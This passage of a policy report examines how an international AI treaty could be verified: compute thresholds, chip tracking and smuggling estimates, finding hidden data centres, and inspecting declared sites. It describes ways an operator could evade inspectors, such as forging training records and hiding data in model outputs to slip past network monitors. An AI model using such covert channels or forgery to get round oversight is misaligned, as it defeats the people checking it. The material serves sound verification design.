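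backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since the totals include every stage of training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic was describing "most" of its models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0, released in June 2026, would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the latest methods. If that is right, 16 H100s would need about 200 years, and small hidden clusters are not yet a way to reach the frontier. Larger hidden clusters could be.

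### What a limit on training misses

A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and later practises tasks such as programming, in a stage called reinforcement learning. Much of the progress in AI now comes from this second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a later model, o3, reached 149 from roughly the same starting point.

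A treaty that counted only pretraining would therefore miss large gains. The two MIRI-style drafts avoid this by defining reinforcement learning as training. However, their limit of 10²³ operations on later training applies to each run separately, so a developer could split a large programme into several runs just below the limit unless the treaty also required inspectors to add up the runs' operations.

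Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, creates another gap because producing those answers is inference and does not count towards a training limit. A model with 200 billion weights needs about 4 × 10²³ operations to write a trillion fragments of text, and a developer could use that text to train a smaller model within the rules. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors could examine the training data for any supervised run, and the list of approved techniques would cover how developers generate data, but nobody would check runs below 10²² operations.

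Using more compute for inference can also make a model more capable directly. A model can solve harder problems if it works through them at length before answering, so an owner can get more from the same weights by using more compute on each question. Daley considers this one reason training compute cannot be a permanent proxy for capability.

Scher and colleagues left inference largely unrestricted because controlling it would require more invasive measures. They wanted governments to act before anyone trained a model that was dangerous simply to run, or that could automate much of AI research. Models may soon be able to do the latter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. A treaty negotiated now might therefore have to restrict how people use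 existing models.

### Lower thresholds and fewer chips

If a threshold becomes less effective over time, the obvious answer is to keep lowering it. Miotti and Wasil's draft provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. In the two MIRI-style drafts, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

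These procedures are much quicker than amending the NPT, but governments could still block a change. Under the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China could veto a lower limit. A country whose companies had just found a more efficient training method would have a strong reason to veto it. The 15-member council in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* decides by majority, which avoids the veto but makes the two leading countries less likely to join.

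Lower thresholds also affect more people. To keep up with sixfold annual improvement, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10²¹ after three years. Sixteen H100s can do that much in three and a half days, so the ban would reach many universities and small companies. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

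Limiting chips would restrict every use of compute, including inference and distillation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would have inspectors track new AI chips from the factory to a registered cluster. It would require factories that inspectors could not monitor to stop making AI chips, and would normally forbid sales to countries outside the treaty. If governments cut the supply sharply, they would seriously harm businesses that already depend on AI services, because those services run on the same chips.

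If large clusters stay in place, a government that decides to break the treaty can act quickly. The cluster of 20,000 chips described in the first section could pass 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping existing chips and the industry that makes them, so that any country that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI.

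### Limits based on capability

A treaty could instead limit what models can do. This would not restrict large models that are harmless, and more efficient training methods would not weaken the limit. The Existential Risk Observatory's *new ai safety treaty paper out* presents a treaty of this kind, in which countries would pause AI development once AI safety institutes, the bodies that test advanced models, judged the risks unacceptable.

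Scher and colleagues say they would also prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the weights exist and someone could steal them. American and Chinese institutes might also disagree about which risks are unacceptable, especially if a pause would hurt one country more than the other.

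In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not go past them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pretraining loss, which developers can measure earlier, shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. Governments could write a similar limit into a treaty. It would still hold if pretraining became more efficient, because developers would reach it with less compute.

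Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees three problems with using loss as a limit. First, loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds to a model's capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit could have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to behave in ways nobody intended. Third, companies could change their training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker.

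Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share the concern about gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so its loss would make it look weak. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing and could be part of a wider set of rules. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

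### Limits on research

The most controversial remedy is to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* lists five kinds of restricted research: better methods for building frontier models, ways of training across many sites or on consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under monitoring. The treaty would forbid anyone to fund, teach or publish banned research.

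To enforce the research ban, governments would rely on whistleblowers, auditors placed inside some organisations and interviews with researchers. They might also monitor where former AI researchers live and work. Scher and colleagues believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They dislike banning research, but argue that without a ban, better algorithms would eventually make any limit on compute ineffective.

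A research ban would face a serious legal obstacle in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers the algorithms behind AI models, though not their weights. It describes classifying AI research as a "classic prior restraint", a government block on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The closest precedent is the secrecy imposed on nuclear weapons research since 1946. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy law was constitutional.

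If AI systems do much of the research themselves, inspectors would learn less about it from interviewing and tracking human researchers, and would have to look at what the chips are doing.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that AI companies use to make models more capable. In its example, a company cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. The limit would cover experiments with new algorithms, reinforcement learning and research by AI systems, since all of them use chips. It would not require anyone to track researchers.

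Someone would have to decide which research makes models more capable and which makes them safer, though a single experiment can do both. Dean and Larsen also concede that companies' own records would not be reliable enough if some companies were determined to cheat. With stronger auditing, they estimate the error could be kept to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company with a million chips could hide the work of 60,000 of them, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in half a day. Such a limit could slow the leading companies considerably, but it could not enforce a ban as strict as MIRI's.

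## Could inspectors find all the chips and data centres?

A limit on compute constrains only the chips that inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and divided enforcement into three tasks: monitoring chips at declared sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that a state has not declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first if thresholds fall. A lower threshold does not make chips at declared sites harder to monitor, but it requires inspectors to find smaller secret sites, which look much like any other building.

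### Building an inventory

Inspectors would start with declarations, as the IAEA does. Each government would list the AI chips in its territory, with their owners and addresses. A few owners would account for most of the chips listed. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Of the compute added since 2022, 72 per cent is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Declarations need only a legal duty to report, but a government or an owner could leave chips out, so inspectors would compare the declarations with other records.

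The best of these are production records. TSMC, which makes almost all the advanced processors, also dominates the packaging step that joins them to their high-bandwidth memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. Each of these processors needs several stacks of it, so the memory makers' shipments limit how many can be assembled. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and that this would be enough today to keep new chips out of secret sites. Such tracking would require access to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere, and would miss chips stolen on the way and all those sold before it began.

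Analysts can use customs records to detect chips that moved after the first sale, by comparing what one country reports exporting with what its trading partner reports importing. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

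Identifying individual shipments is much harder. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the Malaysian gap alone. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, so its search missed shipments with vague labels. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a state can avoid customs checks altogether by making its own chips or relying on older ones.

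Inspectors could also visit data centres and compare the chips' serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. As with nuclear material, they could check a random sample. If an owner declares 100,000 chips but has removed 290, an inspector who asks to see 1,000 serial numbers at random has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. Inspectors could then use cameras to check that nothing leaves between visits. The method needs physical access and honest sales records, and it does not cover buildings the inspectors never enter.

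Comparing the number of chips a company has imported with the number at its sites can show that some are missing, but not where they went. Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia's staff found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Subtracting one figure from the other, as the IAEA does for plutonium, leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips have been smuggled to China, allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went there.

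### Chips that report their own location

Location attestation could replace some of these visits. Servers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is.

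Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the secret key as the weak point. Anyone who extracts it from the chip can send the replies from another device in the approved place while the chip is used elsewhere. Attestation also requires new chips, or a second processor fitted beside each old chip. But a government may find it easier to accept than inspection, because nobody has to enter the building and the chip only has to reveal its general location.

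The US Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of exported chips. The Commerce Department would choose among on-site audits, statements by the companies and location signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

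Even if the technology works, the Chip Security Act would be only a partial model for a treaty. It covers chips that go abroad but not those in American data centres. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the government would have up to a year to impose the requirement and that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors will arrive can borrow chips from another site to replace any that are missing, so inspectors would need to come at random times or at very short notice.

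### Chips sold before the treaty

A treaty signed today would begin with a large stock of untracked chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, estimate that there are 20.2 million chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but had located the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total, partly because it looked only for the largest sites. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s working together could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three days.

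Governments could demand sales records that outside researchers cannot see, so they should do better than this. But errors of that size are easy to make. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a correction in April 2026, when the group found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a residual category. The mistake had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. (An H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the computing power of one H100.)

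Smuggling in breach of American export controls gives some idea of how many chips inspectors could miss. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the compute in the country. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, including some $2.5 billion of servers that prosecutors say employees of the manufacturer Supermicro diverted. Epoch AI then guessed what share of diverted chips had been detected, using a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

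A treaty might do better than the export controls because China would have agreed to it. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so Chinese authorities have had no reason to help find smuggled ones. But if the Chinese government wanted to cheat, smuggled chips would be the obvious choice, since the manufacturer's records place them somewhere else. If the median estimate is right, enough chips have been smuggled to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in four to five days.

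Untracked chips matter less over time if governments start tracking production early. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's total AI computing power has grown at the same pace, about 60 per cent of it comes from chips less than a year old. Governments that began tracking new chips a year before a treaty took effect would therefore have records for most of the world's AI computing power. The older chips would wear out within several years, although a secret project might need them for only a few months.

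### Moving chips into declared sites

Once states have declared their chips, they could move them into a limited number of monitored buildings. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI agreement requires this, for any cluster above its limit of 16 H100s. Large companies could leave their data centres where they are. Universities and smaller firms would move their chips into a larger one and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

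Consolidating chips at declared sites makes them easier to control, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. It also makes cheats easier to catch. If every sizeable cluster has to be at a declared site, a sizeable cluster found anywhere else breaks the treaty, and inspectors do not have to prove what it was computing.

Inspectors could start with clusters of 100,000 chips or more and move on to smaller ones as they gained experience. But this would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

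### How large is a forbidden data centre?

The number of chips a secret training run needs depends on the size of the run, the speed of the chips and how long the cheat is willing to wait:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, these chips draw roughly 40 megawatts. A run of 10²⁴ operations over the same period takes about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts.

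Newer chips need less space and power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that one Nvidia B200, the H100's successor, has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. It draws about 2 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, or about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Chinese chips need more power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. It draws 170 megawatts before cooling, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

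| Operations in 100 days | H100 | B200 | Huawei Ascend (before cooling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 chips, 400 MW | 116,000 chips, 230 MW | 610 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 11,600 chips, 23 MW | 61 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 chips, 4 MW | 1,160 chips, 2.3 MW | 6 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 290 chips, 0.4 MW | 116 chips, 0.23 MW | 0.6 MW |

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set their bans at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so the sites that inspectors would have to find differ a thousandfold in size. A state would need one of the largest data centres in the world to break a 10²⁷ limit in 100 days, but could fit the hardware to break a 10²⁴ limit in a few shipping containers. A low threshold is therefore much harder to police, and states would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved.

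### Searching from above

Large data centres are easy to spot in satellite images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts look for a big, flat-roofed hall, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with large circular fans. Such images can expose false statements. In April 2025 a company building a data centre in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

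Analysts can also estimate a site's computing power from outside. Epoch AI worked out the capacity of the Horinger complex partly from its cooling equipment. In a satellite image, coloured streaks on one building's fans indicated that they were turning, so Epoch concluded that the building was running. But Horinger had been publicly announced, so the analysts knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images good for following construction but poor for finding unknown data centres.

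Software might do some of the searching. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. In Clymer's test it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, but larger data centres are easier to recognise because of their cooling equipment. A data centre of about 10 megawatts needs tall cooling towers yet fits into 2,000 square metres. It stands out because only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres in the United States have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hotel or a hospital. A site with 100 H100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling.

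A developer could also evade a higher threshold by training more slowly in a data centre below the 10-megawatt limit. Someone willing to wait a year instead of 100 days could complete a 10²⁶ run with about 3,200 B200s, which draw just over 6 megawatts.

Thermal cameras detect the heat that chips give off, and Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding disguised sites. They also say that an owner could counter the cameras by putting the data centre underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water.

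### Following the electricity and the money

A data centre uses a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. Inspectors with access to utility records could look for this pattern. They could also use a site's energy use to estimate roughly how many operations it had performed. Without the state's cooperation, foreign governments would have to obtain the records by espionage.

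This method, too, works best for large sites. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines use electricity in a similar pattern, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States. A secret site sized for a training run of 10²⁴ operations would be one among millions of medium-sized commercial customers. A state could also build the data centre next to a power plant and keep it off the public grid.

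Banks could flag large purchases of chips, electrical transformers and cooling equipment, much as they report suspected money laundering. American investigators uncovered an international bribery scheme in the early 2010s after a bank filed one such report. The obvious way to evade these checks is to buy through shell companies, as smugglers of Nvidia chips already do.

### People who know about a secret site

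*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as only a supplement and relies more on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The people who built an undeclared data centre can reveal it, which devices attached to known chips cannot do. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, hardware suppliers and cooling technicians, any of whom might talk or give inconsistent answers.

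Rewards for whistleblowers have worked in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and it once awarded $83 million to three who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. A reward is less useful to an engineer on a secret government project who cannot leave the country or contact an inspector. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors interview employees regularly and in person, so that employees don't have to make contact first. Inspectors could still interview only the employees they know about and are allowed by the state to meet.

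Scher and colleagues are optimistic about whistleblowing because they think governments would sign a strict treaty only if fear of AI were widespread, and in that case some insiders would share the fear. Baker and colleagues say its effectiveness is unclear, since it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A site with 116 chips might need only a few trusted staff.

Using several methods together improves the odds. If three methods each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a site, and each worked independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

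1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 78 per cent

The 40 per cent figure is only an illustration, and real detection methods are not fully independent. For example, a data centre in a mine with its own generators would evade satellites, thermal cameras and the utility's records at the same time.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could find most sites with the computing power of 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips if the owners did not try to hide them. If a state did try, they think inspectors could not rule out a secret site with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They note that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public information and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

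### Underground, underwater or in many places

A secret data centre could be in a disused mine, in a building that looks like a factory, or on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100s. Undersea cables could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts it would need, and the sea would cool it. At a depth of 35 metres, ordinary currents would spread the heat so widely that the temperature change at the surface would be smaller than natural variation. Microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the sound of the transformers, which would usually mean placing them in the state's territorial waters.

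Maintenance is the main obstacle to hiding a data centre under the sea. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many faults in large clusters require a technician to replug or clean a connection, which is extremely difficult in a sealed capsule. Construction would also attract attention, since only about 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps half or fewer can handle power cables of this size. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Technicians could reach the machines there, and deliveries would look like those of any other business.

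A state could also divide a training run among many small sites. Developers have traditionally kept the chips together, but with newer methods each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and then shares a summary of the changes. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes work at Google DeepMind that reduced the communication needed between sites about a hundredfold. The 11,600 B200s for a 10²⁶ run could then be spread across 100 sites, each with 116 chips and drawing less than a quarter of a megawatt.

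Spreading hidden chips across many sites creates problems for a country that cheats. Each site needs a building, a power supply and staff, so more people learn the secret. Dispersal also doesn't reduce the number of chips the country has to hide, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on the search for secret buildings. If the inventory is nearly complete, too few chips are missing for it to matter much whether they are in one place or a hundred.

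States would still need a right to inspect suspicious undeclared sites, like the right the IAEA obtained through the Additional Protocol. Without it, they could not insist on inspecting a site after a tip from a whistleblower or an intelligence agency.

### A state that makes its own chips

Tracking the output of TSMC and the three big memory makers would not cover chips from China's own factories, which are still a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

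China could not easily hide a factory for advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten believe such plants will be too large and complex to keep secret for the next several years. The greater risk is that a known factory produces more than it reports. Inspectors would need to work inside the plant, count the silicon wafers that go in and the working chips that come out, and compare those counts with deliveries of memory.

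Outside estimates are a poor substitute for this access. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treat counts of Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because little information about them is public. A strict treaty would leave little margin for error. If Huawei held back 1 per cent as many chips as it has installed at Horinger, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in five weeks, assuming they ran about as efficiently as H100s.

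## Could inspectors tell what a data centre is computing?

After counting the chips at a declared site, inspectors still need to know what the chips are doing. The MIRI agreement, for example, would let a company keep running a chatbot in a data centre that could also complete a forbidden training run. The building looks the same whichever it is doing, and the operator will not want to hand over its model weights, code or customers' data.

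Baker and colleagues divide the task at a declared site into three questions: whether the operator did the work it reported, whether that work followed the rules, and whether the chips did anything else. Inspectors need all three answers because accurately reported work can still break the rules, and the operator may have left other violations out of the report.

### Snapshots of a model in training

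Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that many later ones build on. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. Software built into the chip would pause it at random moments, perhaps once every ten days, and copy those weights to the operator's own storage. If the operator could predict these moments, it could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The chip would also compute a hash of the copy, which is all that inspectors would see. The hash is a short code that changes completely if a single weight changes but doesn't reveal the weights.

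For every training run, the operator also records the data in the order it was used, the settings and a series of intermediate weights. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes. For each hash, the operator has to produce a training record that leads to the matching weights. To test the record, inspectors start from one set of intermediate weights, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the next recorded set. They repeat only a few stretches, because repeating everything would take as much computing as the original run.

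Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would take worldwide. Suppose there are 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and someone completes a run of 10²⁵ operations in a month. The run occupies about 1,300 chips, and about 95 per cent of them will have saved a snapshot by the end. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of those snapshots, inspectors must examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that takes 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. On otherwise the same assumptions, a lower limit of 10²⁴ operations and today's stock of about 20 million chips would require about 4,600 inspectors.

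The training record is the weakest point because an operator might forge it. For instance, an operator could pass off a snapshot of trained weights as the random weights from which a run begins. Shavit would counter this by making operators generate their starting weights from a public formula. That would also stop them from presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. But researchers have forged records in similar schemes, and Shavit left a reliable test for forgery as an unsolved problem.

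### How many checks are enough?

If an operator has misreported a fraction f of its work, and inspectors repeat n segments chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share misreported | Checks for a 95 per cent chance | Operations hidden in a year at a site with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

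The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of work misreported, not on the size of the site. But at a large site, even a small share is a lot of computing. An operator with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations by misreporting about 0.08 per cent of a year's work, and inspectors would need about 3,800 checks over the year to catch it. To finish within a month, the operator would have to misreport about 1 per cent of that month's work, and about 300 checks that month would be enough. Either way, inspectors need about ten checks a day.

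The formula assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it. If forgeries pass half the time, inspectors need twice as many checks. The operator must also use the hashes to commit to its records before it learns which segments the inspectors will choose. Even perfect sampling of the reported work cannot detect work that the operator left out.

Ten checks a day need not take much computing. A cluster of 200 chips can repeat one minute's work by 20,000 similar chips in about 100 minutes, so it could do 14 checks a day. But inspectors need the model's weights from the start and end of each segment of training they check. Saving the weights every minute during a five-week run would produce about 50,000 files, and Shavit notes that each may take terabytes. If the operator saved them once an hour instead, each check would take 60 times as much computing.

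### Recording traffic on the cables

Shavit's snapshots depend on software inside the operator's chips. Inspectors could instead use network taps, devices that record the data passing through a site's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The device sends inspectors only hashes of the traffic, and the operator stores the traffic itself. When inspectors pick a hash at random, the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation.

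Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. The operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered them.

The device also has to stop the operator from smuggling out the results of secret work. The operator could hide a message in the spare fields of data packets or in the timing of the packets. To prevent this, the device overwrites the spare fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate and sends the packets on a fixed schedule.

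The largest remaining gap is that an operator could hide data in the text its models write. Inspectors cannot always reproduce a model's answer exactly, so they have to tolerate small deviations, which an operator can use as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each text fragment could hide about 0.1 bits. At that rate, a fully occupied site with 200,000 chips could send out 40 megabits a second, or a terabyte in under three days. Sending the 400-gigabyte model described in the first section would take less than a day.

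Taps on the outside cables would also fail to detect an operator secretly training a model and using it inside the building. To detect that, inspectors would need to tap the internal cables. According to Baker and colleagues, tapping every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Taps further from the chips would be easier to install but would miss much of the traffic.

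### Repeating work in a sealed room

Operators will not let inspectors take away their data and weights, so the inspectors would repeat the work on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides guard. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply the chips and make sure nobody tampers with them. The operator controls what leaves the room where the chips are kept, and can block radio signals with metal screening, check departing staff for storage devices, and let out only a short message such as "pass" or "fail". Inspectors could also use the cluster to count the operations in a training run, search its data for forbidden material, or test the finished model.

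An exact match is often hard to obtain. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In a large cluster the order can vary, so two copies of the same training run gradually diverge. Inspectors therefore have to accept a close result, which makes forgery easier.

This problem is shrinking for inference. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already give identical answers if the chips, the software and the number of requests processed together are the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that does this for a leading model, reportedly with little loss of speed. Operators would have to log all these conditions so that inspectors could recreate them.

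An operator could also hide what its chips were doing by claiming that they had repeated earlier calculations. Chips do sometimes repeat work, for example when a fault forces a training run to restart from its last saved weights. The repetition leaves no trace in the finished model, so inspectors could not use the model to check the claim. They could ask for evidence of each fault and investigate any site that reported unusually many.

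The trusted cluster may contain compromised chips. To repeat the work exactly, inspectors need the same type of chip as the operator, and they may distrust the country that designed or made it. A hidden alteration could make the chip report forged work as genuine. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who found that no single technique could rule out such alterations by a highly capable state. Inspectors could convert the operator's programs to run on chips from their own suppliers and compare the results. They could also imitate the suspect chip in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would suit only very small samples.

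### Chips that report their own work

Some AI chips contain a secure enclave, a protected mode that keeps data encrypted and runs only programs the parties have approved. The chip can issue an attestation, a record of which program it ran on which data. An operator could load a model and an inspector could load a test without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

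If every chip issued attestations for every job, inspectors would have a more exact record than any outside measurement could provide. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to convince a rival state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own security technology and that of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but others are permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

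A cheaper option is to attach a separate secure processor to each existing chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

Attestations also depend on the mathematics of digital signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. Any consequence for AI treaties is an inference. If a weakness affected the signatures that chips use, an operator could forge attestations without extracting a secret key from a chip. Some chips might be unable to switch to a safer method because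 part of their security software cannot be changed.

Inspectors could reduce this risk by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics. They could also collect attestations as soon as chips issue them, which would stop an operator from rewriting old records, though not from forging new ones. Network taps rely on hashes, which use different mathematics from signatures, so they might remain reliable even if attestations did not. Power measurements need no signature from the operator's chips.

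### Limits on the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart think restricting the connections between chips is especially promising. In a large training run, chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, while a chatbot sends out only text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips exchange data freely but allow only a narrow connection to the rest of the site.

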